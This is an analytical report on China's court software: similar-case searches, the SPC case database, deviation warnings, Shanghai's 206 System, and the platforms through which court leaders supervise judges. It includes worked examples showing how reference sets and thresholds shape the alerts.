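Officials most readily cite efficiency as their aim. Shanghai's courts want to make judicial work better and faster, and the SPC promises parties that they will no longer have to switch between platforms. But the early systems sometimes added work. Court staff had to scan paper files before any program could read them, and in 2016 the SPC issued guidance on creating electronic files as cases proceeded, partly to relieve staff of this work.

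Officials often call the second aim "unified application of law", which means similar judgments in similar cases. In 2016 Zhou wanted data analysis to unify the standards of judgment and standardise sentences in similar cases. Ten years later the SPC argues that a common platform will bring common rules, standards and procedures. Shanghai's courts say their project should improve the consistency of judgments, among other things. None of these documents explains how to decide which cases are alike, although consistency depends on that choice.

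The aim of reducing errors is clearest in the 206 System. Cui presented it as part of a reform to make the trial, rather than the police file, decisive in criminal cases. Software that checks evidence against set standards could help judges question what the police submit, which they have traditionally found hard to do. The SPC reports that courts acquitted 39 wrongly convicted people on retrial in 2025, down from 116 in 2021. It credits this to the trial reform as a whole and does not single out software. The number could also have fallen because courts reopened fewer doubtful convictions.

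Party leadership appears mostly as the source of the mandate. The SPC describes the single network as carrying out the party centre's decisions, and its work report again commits to the party's absolute leadership. The technical aims concern supervision, which courts can use for political or ordinary purposes. A system that alerts a court president to late judgments can also alert them to sensitive ones. In the 2019–2023 plan, the SPC wrote of building a "digital big-data iron cage" around adjudicators, which suggests preventing abuses of power as well as limiting judges' choices.

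### Is control the purpose or a side effect?

Researchers largely agree about what the courts have built but disagree about why. According to Papagianneas and Junius, the legal scholar George Zheng was among the few to recognise that smart courts belong to a wider policy push for hierarchical control. He also argued that China was moving towards a system of case law that runs on algorithms. Chinese judges traditionally work from statutes, and precedents do not bind them as they bind judges in England. Software that keeps showing them earlier judgments could give precedents some of that force.

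Rachel Stern and her colleagues are more sceptical. They suspect that courts adopt technology more for political credit than to improve administration, and they worry that constant surveillance will make judges cautious. The SPC has itself complained about courts that build systems and hardly use them, which supports the first suspicion. Papagianneas and Junius object that these scholars treat control as an unfortunate side effect and measure Chinese courts against liberal ideas of fairness. They studied official plans, rules and white papers, and found that officials value consistent procedure because it serves the party's legitimacy, social stability and users' convenience. By that standard, software makes justice "fairer" partly because it helps the party-state intervene when it thinks it must.

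Official documents support the view that closer supervision was intended. Zhou asked in 2016 for traces of every step, and the SPC has repeated the demand ever since. But these texts are better evidence of what leaders in Beijing want than of why a court in Jiangxi bought an AI assistant for its judges. They also cover procedures and consistency far more than the outcomes of particular cases.

*Digitalization of PRC's Judicial System* (Rysakova, 2025) examines the gap between Beijing's wishes and local practice, and describes the result as a mosaic. The SPC built the public platforms, while local courts and regional governments developed the internal systems, such as Shanghai's 206 System, Beijing's "Judge Rui" and a Zhejiang program for financial disputes. In Rysakova's account, central leaders deliberately phrase their goals vaguely so that regions can adapt them, though regions may not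 go beyond them. This encouraged invention but later made it difficult to build a single national system. Shanghai's digital court alone draws on 140 categories of social and economic data from other agencies, which a poorer province could not easily copy.

The single network fits both accounts. It shows that the SPC wants central control, but also how little it had gained in the twelve years after it first claimed the right to plan every court's systems. If Rysakova is right, provinces will keep adding their own modules to the national platform, and judges in Shanghai and Qinghai will still see different alerts. If the platform works as Zhang Jun intends, those differences should shrink, and the SPC will make many of the choices that local courts and their contractors make now.

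## How do similar-case searches and deviation warnings steer a judgment?

Chinese courts use software to make judgments more consistent. Someone first breaks the facts of a case into set elements, which a search uses to find earlier judgments. The Supreme People's Court (SPC) requires this search in certain cases. Only some courts have software that then suggests a result and compares the judge's draft with the earlier judgments. If the draft differs too much, the software sends the judge or a superior an automatic alert called a deviation warning.

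| Step | Required by national rules? |
| --- | --- |
| Breaking the facts into elements | No, but SPC policy promotes it, mainly for simple cases |
| Searching for similar cases | Yes, in the situations that the SPC lists |
| Recording the search | Yes, in a report that goes into the case file |
| Suggesting a result | No, only some courts do this |
| Comparing the draft automatically | No, only some courts do this |
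| Sending an alert | No, only some courts do this |
| Explaining a departure | Partly: the judge must give reasons if a party has cited certain officially selected cases |

A mistake early in the chain affects everything after it. If a program misses an element, the search finds the wrong cases, and a sound draft can then look like a deviation.

### Breaking a case into elements

Chinese courts call the method of deciding a case element by element "key-factor trial" (要素式审判), and many used it before they had smart-court software. Zou Bihua, a vice-president of Shanghai's high court who promoted the method until his death, set out nine steps. The judge establishes what the claimant is asking for, then finds the legal rule behind the claim and any rule behind the defence. The judge splits those rules into elements, checks the parties' claims against them and picks out the points in dispute.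 The judge then examines the evidence on each point, confirms the facts and matches every fact to an element.

The method helps a busy judge avoid overlooking an issue. It also turns a story into a list of values that a program can store and compare. In 2016 the Supreme People's Court (SPC) told courts to separate simple cases from complex ones, reasoning that more than 70% of cases have undisputed facts and clear law. Parties now supply many of the elements themselves, on a form whose designer influences which facts the judge reads first. In the first nine months of 2026, 74.3% of parties and lawyers chose an element-based complaint form when they applied to file a case, according to the SPC's *最高人民法院公布2026年前三季度司法审判工作主要数据* (2026).

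Some facts are hard to capture in a checklist. Computer scientists who built a program to inspect theft judgments reduced each case to the prison term, the value of the stolen goods and nine yes-or-no questions. These included whether the thief broke into a home, carried a weapon, surrendered voluntarily, or returned the goods or compensated the victim. A thief who repaid half the loss had to count as either a yes or a no. The list also had no entry for someone who played only a small part in a group theft.

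Programs can also misread the file. Shuai Yinan (2020) gives the example of voluntary surrender in *人工智能辅助司法裁判的现实可能与必要限度*, an article on the limits of AI in Chinese courts. A program easily recognises surrender from the standard phrase, but may miss it if the file says that the defendant came to the police with his parents, or ran to the police station after his sister scolded him. The program would then compare him with defendants who never gave themselves up.

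### The duty to search

The search duty grew out of the reform that stopped court leaders from approving judgments in cases they had not heard. China Justice Observer's *Why China Establishes Guiding Case System and Similar Case Retrieval System?* (2020) summarises an article in which two SPC judges, Liu Shude and Hu Jixian, explained the reasons for the duty. The public complained that similar cases had different results. The courts blamed vague and incomplete laws, judges' uneven ability and the lack of effective limits on discretion. The SPC also wanted a substitute for the old review of draft judgments.

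In May 2017, a Supreme People's Court (SPC) document took effect that told all courts to set up compulsory searches for similar and related cases. Many judges already searched databases because legislation left so many gaps, according to *Supreme People’s Court to require prior case search* (2017), a post on Susan Finder's blog, Supreme People's Court Monitor. That August, the SPC added that judges should look for similar cases that their own court had decided or was still hearing, and write a report. It named the tools they should use, including the public judgments site.

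The 2020 rules, which took effect on 31 July, are more precise. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People’s Court’s new guidance on similar case search* (2020), a judge must search before a case goes to a meeting of professional judges or the adjudication committee, when the legal rule is unclear or courts have applied it inconsistently, or when a court president or division chief demands a search as part of their supervision. A final clause covers other situations that call for a search, but a routine case with a clear rule doesn't need one. The power to demand a search is useful to leaders because, although they may not say which outcome they favour in someone else's case, they can make the judge look at judgments that went the other way.

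The rules also fix the order of the search. The SPC's guiding cases come first, followed by its other selected cases and its own judgments, then those of the provincial high court, and finally those of the court above and the judge's own court. A judge who finds a similar case at one level need not search the levels below. Apart from guiding cases, judgments from the last three years have priority. Courts in Beijing and Jiangsu had already adopted their own search rules. The law firm Han Kun says Beijing's rules, from December 2019, are more detailed than the national ones.

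Formally, the judge in charge of the case does the search and is responsible for its accuracy, but a student intern may start the work. In *How “Case Law” Works in the Chinese Courts*, Yuan (2022) describes doing such searches as an intern at three levels of court. The judge's assistant usually checked the results before they went to the judge. The search report must record the database, the method and how the judge used the results, but it is confidential, so parties can test the search only by citing cases themselves. If they cite a guiding case, the judgment must state whether the court followed it and why. The 2020 rules let judges respond to other cases more informally, for example at the hearing.

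A judge searching for similar cases has to decide what counts as similar. Yu Tongzhi, an SPC judge, proposed a test in 2013, which China Justice Observer's *How Chinese Judges Search for Similar Cases* (2020) summarises. All the "necessary facts", those on which the disputed legal point depends, must match, and the remaining differences must not be enough to change the legal result. But the facts rarely match completely, so a judge has to define the necessary facts more broadly or more narrowly. The article describes this as a paradox, because the SPC introduced the search partly to limit judges' discretion, yet judges need discretion to carry it out. If a program does the matching, its designer has already chosen how broadly to define the necessary facts, so the judge no longer makes that choice.

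### The People's Court Case Database

Under the 2020 rules, judges could choose from a wide range of judgments in the SPC's databases or others. On 27 February 2024 the SPC opened the People's Court Case Database, which contains only cases it has selected and edited. Finder's *Update on the People's Court Case Database* describes the procedure. Lower courts, universities and members of the public can propose a case. Judges in the relevant SPC division discuss whether it applies the law properly, gives good reasons and has a suitable "value orientation". An SPC leader must approve it, and the SPC's Research Office then checks its form and content with the help of experts. The SPC can later remove a case it no longer considers appropriate.

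In May 2024 the SPC issued rules for using the database. Article 19, as translated in Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Working Procedures*, requires courts to search the database "when hearing a case" and to decide with reference to similar cases they find there. Read literally, this applies to every case, but Finder reads it more narrowly, as a duty judges have when they conduct a similar-case search. Under Article 22, the use of database cases counts in the evaluation of a court's work, and Finder reports that it also counts in judges' own appraisals.

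Article 4 may be the Case Database's most important rule for judges' discretion. It normally limits the database to two reference cases on any specific legal question. If courts disagree about a question, a search of ordinary judgments shows the disagreement, and a judge can choose the better argument. The Case Database is more likely to show the answer the SPC prefers. This saves time and helps inexperienced judges avoid copying a bad judgment. But the SPC has largely made the choice before the judge starts to search, and a judge who sees only one side may not realise that other courts disagree.

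The collection is still far smaller than the public judgments site. In mid-July 2025 it held 5,040 cases, about 43% civil and nearly 38% criminal (Cao, 2025, *Top court adds over 5,000 cases in online archive*). Finder's search of the new database for "sexual harassment" found three cases. The experienced judges she asked said they used it and found it helpful, but some complained that it had too few cases on each subject to compare. One said the summaries left out too many facts, as well as the parties' names and case numbers, which made the original judgments hard to find. Without the original, a judge cannot easily check whether the editors left out a fact that explains the result.

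Policy also influences which cases enter the database. In 2025 the SPC added more cases on technological innovation and business development after suggestions from national legislators (Cao, 2026, *Feedback helps top court upgrade case database*). In a July 2026 speech that the SPC published, Sun Zhenping, head of its political department, described the database as real-time, authoritative guidance for lower courts.

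Two reference cases per question are far too few to calculate an average sentence, so a program that compares sentences needs the much larger body of ordinary judgments. The SPC's direct control over the Case Database therefore mainly affects how judges interpret the law, while the designers of local systems have more influence over the sentencing figures.

### Guiding cases and common-law precedent

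The SPC created guiding cases in 2010 and issues few of them each year. They have the highest status of any selected cases, and judges must refer to them unless a later law or judicial interpretation conflicts with them. Han Kun considers them binding in practice, and the SPC's English summary of the 2020 rules, in China Daily's *SPC issues guidance on case retrieval for consistency in legal decisions* (2020), even states that judges must comply with them.

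The Case Database includes the guiding cases and adds a new category, reference cases, which rank below guiding cases and above all others. A judge may adopt a reference case's reasoning but cannot use the case as the legal basis of a judgment. Finder understands that the judge need not cite it either, so a reference case can influence a judgment without appearing in it. But if a prosecutor, party or lawyer cites a database case, the judge must respond in the written reasons. This is stricter than the 2020 rules, under which Finder had expected judges to answer orally to avoid the risk of putting their views in writing.

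In a common-law country such as England, by contrast, a ruling on a point of law binds lower courts because a higher court made it while deciding a real dispute, and nobody has to select it afterwards. Judges can openly explain why their case differs from the earlier one. In China, a county court's judgment can become a reference case if the SPC chooses it. In comments reprinted in Supreme People's Court Monitor's *How “Case Law” Works in the Chinese Courts: Comments and Response*, the legal scholar Donald Clarke compares the Chinese use of cases to a bureaucracy trying to reduce errors. He points out that searchers give little value to cases more than three years old. Age would matter much less if judges were looking for lasting principles.

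### From a search to an alert

A similar-case search leaves the judge to decide whether a draft departs too far from earlier judgments, while a deviation warning leaves that to a program. Shuai describes a system that alerts the judge when a draft clearly differs from 85% of the similar judgments of the same court and the courts above it. If the judge keeps the draft, the system sends it to the division chief for discussion. In other systems, the judge cannot move the case to the next stage while the deviation is too large. Shuai expects judges to change the draft because that is less trouble, which would make the software the real decision-maker. Shuai proposes that judges be free to reject an alert on any matter of discretion, with no adverse consequences unless a formal retrial procedure begins.

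Some alerts go to the judge's superiors instead of the judge. *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?*, an early 2019 article in The Diplomat by Meng Yu and Guodong Du of China Justice Observer, reports that the system sends them an "abnormal judgment warning" so that they can start supervision. Courts used it mainly for sentencing. Under the SPC's 2015 rules, leaders already had to step in when a judgment conflicted with earlier ones from the same court or a higher one. The alert lets them find such conflicts without reading the drafts, and some courts now build it into wider supervision platforms.

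The judges Yu and Du spoke to found that the cases the systems suggested were often not similar enough to be useful. Experienced judges saw little need for the suggestions, while newer judges were glad to learn from them. A poor suggestion does little harm if the judge can ignore it, but poor matching matters more when the same program also produces the deviation warnings.

The theft program described earlier gives some idea of how often alerts can be wrong. Its designers tested it on 41,418 judgments. It compared each sentence with those in the most similar cases and, across all the settings they tried, flagged 254 that differed greatly. The designers read these judgments and considered 157 of the sentences unreasonable and 97 reasonable, so almost two in five alerts would have questioned a judge who had done nothing wrong. But a supervisor would have had to read only 254 judgments to find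 the 157 doubtful ones, and no division chief could search all 41,418 by hand. The designers did not check the rest, so the program may have missed many more.

### The arithmetic of a warning

In this invented example, a court's software finds that similar thefts received an average of 24 months, with a standard deviation of 6 months. It issues an alert when a draft sentence is more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average, or below 15 months or above 33. A judge drafts a sentence of 12 months for a defendant who repaid the victim. The software flags it because it is 2 standard deviations below the average. The judge can remove the alert by adding three months to the sentence.

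If the designer had restricted the reference set to defendants who repaid their victims, the result would differ even with the same judge, defendant and law. Those defendants received 15 months on average, with a spread of 4. The same 12-month draft is then (12 − 15) / 4 = −0.75 spreads from the average, and it passes.

The broad set also makes some unusual sentences look normal. If a fifth of the defendants repaid their victims, the others must have averaged about 26 months, also with a spread of about 4 months. The table compares three drafts against both kinds of reference set.

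| Draft | Defendant | Against all similar thefts | Against defendants in the same position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | Repaid | 2 below, alert | 0.75 below, no alert |
| 24 months | Repaid | Exactly average, no alert | 2.25 above, alert |
| 18 months | Did not repay | 1 below, no alert | About 2.1 below, alert |

A defendant who repaid everything and still got 24 months could fairly complain, but the sentence looks normal in the broad set. More than half of the variance in that set comes from the difference between defendants who repaid and those who did not. A court that treated all of this variance as inconsistency would be trying to remove a distinction that judges had good reason to make.

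Narrowing the set can also make the comparison less useful. If the designer also matched the defendants' age, record, role and county, there might be six cases left, too few for a reliable average or spread. If judges could narrow the set themselves, a judge who wanted a lenient sentence could keep adding conditions until the alert disappeared.

The number of alerts also depends on the threshold. If sentences follow a bell curve, about 13% of them lie more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average, so a judge with 300 such cases a year would get about 40 alerts. A threshold of 2 standard deviations would produce about 14. The 85% rule that Shuai describes doesn't use standard deviations, but somebody still has to decide how large a difference counts as clear. In the example's broad set, a draft of 12 months is more than five months away from about 88% of the earlier sentences and more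 than six months away from about 84%. The software would therefore flag the draft if the designer chose five months, but not if the designer chose six.

The prosecutor can also influence the reference set. Shuai gives the example of people who took virtual property, such as items in online games, before the SPC had clarified the law. Some courts convicted them of theft and others of illegally obtaining data from a computer system. The software showed judges cases that matched the charge in the indictment, so a judge who was unsure which offence applied would see mostly judgments that agreed with the prosecutor's charge.

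### Traffic accidents in Sichuan

In 2017 Sichuan's high court set up a team to build a system for traffic accident disputes. Programmers from the company Galawxy worked with legal scholars from Sichuan University and with Chengdu judges from different court levels. The program reads the police record and extracts facts about the weather, the road, the traffic lights, the vehicles and the drivers. It matches each fact to a legal rule, such as the duty of care or the rules on driving licences. It then looks for patterns in tens of thousands of police decisions and court judgments and suggests a solution.

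Traffic accidents suit this treatment because they are common, the important facts recur and most disputes are about how to divide the cost. A driver and an injured cyclist may gain a lot from a quick estimate of what a court would probably award. Traffic police, courts and mediation centres across the province use the system, and parties can see its suggestions on online mediation platforms.

The program learns from police decisions as well as judgments. If judges have tended to correct the police on some point, for example by blaming cyclists less often, the program may mix the two views into one norm and show it to both police and judges. When parties accept the program's suggestion in mediation, the court writes no judgment, so frequent settlements leave fewer new judgments that could show the suggestions were wrong. An unusual accident is more likely to get a fresh look if the parties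 refuse to settle and the judge looks beyond the suggestion.

### The 206 System in Shanghai

The 206 System, which Shanghai's high court built with iFlytek, covers a criminal case from the police investigation to the judgment and beyond. Its designers wrote evidence standards for 71 common offences. The police see a checklist of the evidence they need for each offence, and the software checks each item for defects. It also examines how the items fit together, looks for contradictions between a suspect's confessions and gives officers model questions for interrogations.

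The version for prosecutors contains arrest and prosecution thresholds for 71 types of offence. If the software recommends against an arrest and the prosecutor approves it anyway, the prosecutor may have to justify the decision or face a later check. This warning favours the suspect because it makes detention harder to approve.

In court, a speech-recognition program follows the hearing and shows the relevant statements, warrants or videos on screens in front of the judge, the prosecutor and the defence. Shanghai's No. 2 Intermediate Court first used it in public in January 2019, in a trial for robbery and murder. Once the evidence is on screen, the system assesses whether it forms a chain that meets the legal standard of proof. The system also has a sentencing model, which Shuai reports was trained on 300,000 theft cases from across the country.

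The strongest argument for the 206 System is that it can catch weak evidence early. If the police learn within days that a witness statement lacks a signature or that nobody has tested a knife for fingerprints, they can often still fix the problem. By the trial, months later, the witness may have forgotten and the fingerprints may be gone. The judge then has to acquit someone who may be guilty or convict on poor evidence. An early warning can also spare an innocent person months in detention.

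### One standard for police, prosecutors and courts

Since December 2018, the 206 System has connected Shanghai's police, prosecutors and courts, letting them handle a criminal case online from the first police file to parole. The city's high court wants to extend these links. In a tender for a criminal case network, it asks for 21 shared workflows that run through a hub belonging to the party's political-legal committee. Before a case moves from one agency to the next, software would check it against rules that a joint working group has approved. A language model would read the file and suggest a sentencing range based partly on similar cases. The court's system would also compare its suggested sentence with the prosecutor's proposal.

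That comparison could strengthen the court by giving a judge grounds to question a proposal that seems too harsh. But the effect depends on whether the court's norm is independent of prosecutors' proposals. If most past sentences followed those proposals, a model trained on those sentences would tend to match the next proposal too. Prosecutors also search for similar cases. Guidelines issued in 2023 require Beijing's prosecutors to do so in specified situations, such as when a planned decision might conflict with earlier ones from their own office or the one above it.

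The shared evidence standard raises a more serious problem. A trial protects a defendant partly because the judge looks at the case afresh and may notice what the police and prosecutors overlooked. A judge who uses the same checklist as they do is likely to overlook the same things. A confession that the police obtained by threats can have every signature the checklist requires, and the model questions may help officers produce a complete file without making it more accurate. A judge who doubts the file also has to explain why it is inadequate after the software has passed it twice.

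A calculation with invented figures shows when this matters. Suppose 1,000 criminal files each contain a serious flaw. If police, prosecutors and judges check them separately and each group catches 80% of the flaws that reach it, 200 get past the police, 40 past the prosecutors and 8 past the judges. If all three instead rely entirely on a shared checklist that catches 95%, 50 get through. The checklist catches more flaws than any one group would, but it lets through about six times as many as the three groups checking separately.

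Chinese courts have often coordinated with the police and prosecutors instead of checking their work. If the police catch 80% of 1,000 flawed files, and prosecutors and then judges each catch only a tenth of what is left, 162 flawed files get through. The 206 System's shared checklist would cut that number by more than two thirds. The system could therefore prevent many wrongful convictions where judges rarely question the police, but it could do harm where they have begun to.

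## How do court leaders supervise judges through case-handling software?

A division chief who receives a warning about an unusual draft judgment has limited power to act on it. Since 2015, Chinese court leaders have not been allowed to approve or rewrite judgments in cases they did not hear, but they have kept some powers to monitor those cases and question the judge. Courts call these powers "trial supervision and management" (审判监督管理). Several courts have built them into the software that judges use every day. The software picks out cases for a leader to look at, lists the permitted steps and records which one the leader takes.

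### The Four Types of Cases

Leaders may not supervise every case in this way. The 2015 rules on judicial responsibility let them demand a report from the judge in four situations, which courts call the Four Types of Cases:

- group disputes that may affect social stability;
- difficult and complicated cases with a significant impact on society;
- cases in which the judgment may conflict with an earlier one from the same court or a higher court;
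- cases in which someone has reported the judge for breaking the rules.

A court leader may read a case file because eighty people might protest or because the judge might have taken a bribe, and the leader has the same powers in both situations.

The 2015 rules did not say exactly which cases belonged on the list or what a leader could do about them, so local courts wrote their own measures. Hunan and Ningxia issued theirs in 2018, and Shenzhen and Jilin followed in 2019. Jilin also listed things that leaders must not do. In November 2021 the Supreme People's Court (SPC) issued national Guiding Opinions on the Four Types. According to Papagianneas, the SPC explained that some courts had neglected supervision, some had applied the Four Types too broadly, and others had in effect brought back case approval.

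Article 10 of the Guiding Opinions sets out what a leader may do:

- ask the judge or panel to report on progress;
- read the case materials;
- attend the hearing;
- ask the judges to reconsider their decision and report back;
- send the case to a meeting of professional judges or to the adjudication committee;
- report the case to a higher court.

Leaders may also take other "necessary" measures that fit their position. Under the article, none of this counts as interference if leaders stay within their authority. Leaders wanted that assurance because a recorded intervention can damage their careers.

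The Guiding Opinions still leave leaders a lot of discretion. Article 7 lets them use the same measures in cases outside the Four Types where this is "otherwise necessary", and no article specifies which measure suits which case. Leaders must record what they do, but the SPC did not set a procedure for recording it. It also did not copy Jilin's list of forbidden actions or expressly ban oral instructions, which were the usual way to influence a judge under the old approval system.

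### Jiangxi's platform

Supervision of sensitive cases depends on finding them early, and Jiangxi's courts were bad at this. The staff who registered new cases were supposed to spot the sensitive ones and tell court leaders, but they had no fixed procedure and relied on their own judgment. Leaders heard about some cases too late.

The province's high court responded with a "trial e-management" platform, separate from the e-assistant it had built for judges. When a court registers a case, the program reads the digital file, extracts the data, compares them with other cases and produces a risk assessment. If it places the case among the Four Types, it immediately alerts a court leader, who must choose a supervisory measure on the platform. The platform records the choice. The high court describes the sorting as AI but gives no figures for how many cases the program wrongly flags or misses.

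The platform also handles disagreements between courts. When an appeal court reverses a judgment or sends it back, the platform notifies the judge who wrote it and prompts them to reply. The judge can object, and the appeal judge can answer. If they still disagree, a review committee of the high court takes up the case. The platform picks eligible members from a database, opens an online discussion for them and keeps their opinions permanently.

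This is the only function of the platform that gives junior judges a formal chance to answer a superior, and they seem to have made little use of it. According to the high court's own report on the project, first-instance judges were reluctant to object, and appeal judges disliked it when they did. First-instance judges have reason to be reluctant, since reversals lower their court's ranking and hurt its performance evaluation, and the court above will keep hearing appeals from their rulings even if they win an objection.

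Other functions deal with delay and carelessness. The platform collects every overdue case in the province and looks for the cause of the delay. If a case record is missing information, the judge gets a daily reminder until it is complete. The platform also checks for procedural errors at 41 "integrity risk" points in each case and sends a warning if it finds one. The label suggests corruption, which matters because a higher court can use the platform's data to evaluate judges and their leaders. But a procedural error is weak evidence of corruption, since overworked judges make mistakes too.

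### Yibin's platform

Yibin's intermediate court wrote detailed rules before it built the software. Its 2017 measures let leaders approve procedural steps but required them to take any question about the outcome to a meeting of professional judges or to the adjudication committee. The measures banned oral instructions as a hidden form of case approval.

In 2018 the court defined the Four Types more precisely. They included disputes with many litigants (such as labour disputes), cases about criminal gangs, and cases in which one party was a government department of the same rank as the court. A judge hearing a case against the local government may well need protection from it, but the rule brings in court leaders, who have to work with that government. They might shield the judge or pass on the government's pressure.

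The 2018 measures also allowed "silent supervision". Leaders could follow a case on the platform, read the file, attend the hearing and send the judge earlier judgments for reference. When necessary, they could replace the judge or the whole panel. Replacing judges is probably the strongest of these powers, because it may let leaders decide who writes a judgment they are not allowed to change themselves.

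The software turned these rules into a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. The court drew up separate lists of items for criminal, civil and administrative cases. Anyone who has the lists can work out why the program flagged a case.

### A wage dispute, step by step

In a hypothetical case, eighty workers sue a furniture factory in one of Yibin's counties for four months' unpaid wages. The steps in this example follow the court's rules and its description of the platform.

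The county court registers the claim, and the program extracts the type of dispute and the number of claimants. Because it is a labour dispute with many litigants, the program places it among the Four Types as a possible threat to stability, although the law involved is not difficult. If one worker had brought the same claim, it would probably have gone to a single judge without any alert.

A vice-president of the court receives the alert and the reasons for it, and a colour on the screen shows how far supervision has progressed. The vice-president can decide that the case needs no supervision, but the platform records that decision, as well as any failure to respond.

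Each court sets in advance how sensitive a case must be before the court above it is alerted. If a county court's case meets that threshold, the intermediate court also receives a warning. It can leave supervision to the county court or take over and give guidance through the platform. An appeal may therefore go to a court that has already advised on the case.

The vice-president then selects measures from a list, perhaps asking the judge for a progress report and sending some earlier wage judgments. The platform can also search for similar cases and relevant laws. If the program had missed the case, the judge, a leader or the staff who register cases could have started supervision with one click. A judge might do this to share responsibility for an unpopular result, so the court lets a leader stop the process if the case is not one of the Four Types.

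If a judge misses a deadline, the platform can freeze the case until the judge has reported to a leader and the leader has released it. This makes it difficult to let a case drag on, but it also makes the judge dependent on a leader to continue.

Finally, the judge intends to order the factory to pay everything at once. The vice-president fears that the factory will close and its other workers will protest. The vice-president may not rewrite the judgment or tell the judge what to write, but can send the case to the adjudication committee, whose decision is binding. The platform permanently records each measure, when the leader took it and its result.

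The workers might gain from the leader's involvement, because a court leader who wants to avoid a protest has a good reason to get them paid quickly. They might also lose, if the leader thinks keeping the factory open matters more than their back pay. In either case, the leader got involved because of the number of claimants, and the workers' legal right to their wages would have been the same without the alert.

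### Shanghai's small models

Shanghai's courts took a different approach in 2023, when they began building their "digital court" from many small programs that each look for one kind of mistake. Jia Yu (2024) explains the method in the article *论数字法院* ("On Digital Courts"). Jia was president of Shanghai's high court at the time, so he was describing his own project.

Jia complains that technology companies used to build large systems without knowing much about how judges work, and that judges hardly used some of the expensive ones. In Shanghai, a judge who notices a recurring mistake proposes a rule for finding it. For example, courts can ban debtors who do not pay from making expensive purchases, and sometimes forget to lift the ban after they have paid. A program can find these mistakes by comparing the list of banned people with the list of people whose cases are complete.

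A proposed rule becomes a warning in several steps. The project team turns the rule into a model and runs it on their own court's past cases, and someone checks every flagged case. If enough of the flags are correct, the team runs the model on past cases from the whole city, and each court checks its own flagged cases. The team then adds the model to the case-handling system on a trial basis, so that it runs when a case reaches a certain stage, such as filing or closing. Judges who receive a warning say whether it helped. The team adjusts a model that gives too many warnings or unhelpful ones, and removes it if the changes do not work.

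By June 2024 Shanghai's courts had proposed more than 6,000 models and built 1,390. They had approved more than 590 for wider use and added more than 320 to the case system, so about one proposal in twenty had become a live warning. The checks should keep false alarms down, but they reveal less about what a model misses, because people check only the cases it flags.

The models draw on 4.83 million judgments and other court documents from six years, which software has broken down into more than 1.34 billion pieces of data. This lets them find patterns that no single judge could see. For example, Shanghai number plates are valuable enough for courts to auction, and one model searched for people who had used forged car sale contracts to sue defunct companies and collect the auction money. Each lawsuit might have looked ordinary to the judge who heard it, but the model produced 923 leads.

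### What the warnings check

The Shanghai courts' specification for new supervision software lists 244 warnings about the handling of cases, 49 of which concern the wording of judgments and other documents. The courts want a contractor to finish the work by the end of 2026.

Some of the warnings protect the parties. One appears when a criminal judgment leaves out the defence lawyer's opinion. Another checks whether a judgment responds to a guiding case that someone cited, as the SPC's rules require.

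Other warnings serve the state's political interests. In civil and commercial cases that involve China's measures against foreign sanctions, one warning reminds the judge to enter the case on a platform for major and sensitive cases and report it to the courts above before giving judgment. The duty to report presumably exists without the software, but the warning makes it hard to forget, and higher courts learn of the case while they can still influence the result without an appeal. The software itself does not determine the decision. Another warning checks how judgments refer to Taiwan. The specification lists "political" compliance in wording among the aims of this group of warnings.

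Under Shanghai's specification for software that assists judges, a program checks a party's history of petitions, which are complaints to the authorities outside the normal appeal process. When a judge opens the page on a party, the program searches petition records from all of the city's courts, summarises what it finds, labels the person's petition risk and sends the result to the judge. Papagianneas cites research showing that protests and petitions, or the threat of them, have often helped litigants to get their way. The label may therefore tempt a judge to placate a persistent complainer at the other party's expense. It could also make the judge less willing to believe someone who has complained for good reason.

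### Who receives a warning, and what happens if the judge ignores it

Shanghai's supervision specification sorts warnings by risk. Some appear quietly on the page, while others open a pop-up that the judge cannot overlook. The judge with main responsibility for the case gets the pop-up, and the other judges and the clerk see a notice. If judges leave low-risk warnings unanswered for a long time, the system can temporarily turn them into pop-ups. Judges mark each warning as helpful or unhelpful and can add what they did in response, such as checking and changing the draft.

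Court leaders use these answers in management. The software reports how promptly each court responds to its warnings. It also ranks courts and divisions by how many models they have built, and names the best on a "red flower list". This gives courts a reason to create more warnings, though the share that judges find helpful also counts.

Jia describes how courts handle the mistakes that the models find. Courts notify the judge of minor flaws, order the correction of procedural errors and use formal retrial procedures for serious errors. If a judge ignores a warning, seriously breaks the law or procedure and causes a major error, the court investigates both the case and the judge. Ignoring a warning does not trigger this investigation by itself, but the warning is evidence that the judge knew of the problem. Under lifelong liability, a cautious judge may therefore follow the warning even when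 the software is wrong.

Small differences in software design can change how much pressure a warning puts on a judge. Shanghai has ordered a program that sends court documents to the parties but holds one back if it finds a problem with the wording. The judge can correct the document or ignore the warning, and if the judge does nothing within 24 hours of the warning, the program sends the document anyway. In Yibin, by contrast, a frozen case stays frozen until a court leader releases it.

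### The review system

Since 2023 the SPC has also encouraged court leaders to read draft judgments before they are issued, a practice called *yuehe* (阅核), or the review system. It closely resembles the case approval that the 2015 reform abolished, but Zhang Jun, the SPC's president, maintains that it is different. Under case approval, a leader could replace the judge's decision. A leader who disagrees with a draft under the review system may ask the judges to reconsider it or refer the case to a meeting of professional judges or the adjudication committee, but may not impose another result.

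This is a real difference in the rules, and the referral powers are the same ones the 2021 Guiding Opinions gave leaders for the Four Types. In practice, the difference depends on whether judges feel able to keep a draft that a leader has questioned. A judge whose promotion depends on that leader may revise the draft after one doubtful remark, and the final judgment will not show the change.

Court leaders cannot read every draft, so software helps them choose which to review. Jia calls this "smart review" and gives an example from Shanghai, where data showed that a few lawyers or other representatives won suspended sentences for their clients far more often than normal. Jia regards this as a serious corruption risk. The system now monitors these people's cases and alerts court leaders, who must review the drafts closely within a set time.

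Corruption of this kind does happen, and a judge who takes bribes will not report it. But a lawyer's clients can get suspended sentences at a high rate for innocent reasons. Some lawyers mostly take minor cases, some are good at persuading clients to compensate the victim, and some are lucky. Suppose 30% of defendants get suspended sentences and 1,000 honest lawyers have 20 clients each. If the system flags every lawyer whose clients get them at least half the time, it will flag about 48 of these lawyers by chance.

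The alert also applies only to lenient sentences. In Jia's example, a suspended sentence brings scrutiny if the defendant's lawyer is on the list, but he mentions no alert for lawyers whose clients go to prison unusually often. A judge can therefore avoid questions by sending the defendant to prison. The defendant may have chosen the lawyer without knowing about the list, and has no way to find out whether it affected the sentence.

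Fan Chuanming, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, criticises the wider change in *被敞视的法官* (2024), an article on judges under observation. He thinks promoting the review system strengthens the old hierarchy, even though official documents refer to flatter management. In his view, software has added close supervision to that hierarchy, because leaders no longer have to wait for judges to bring them files.

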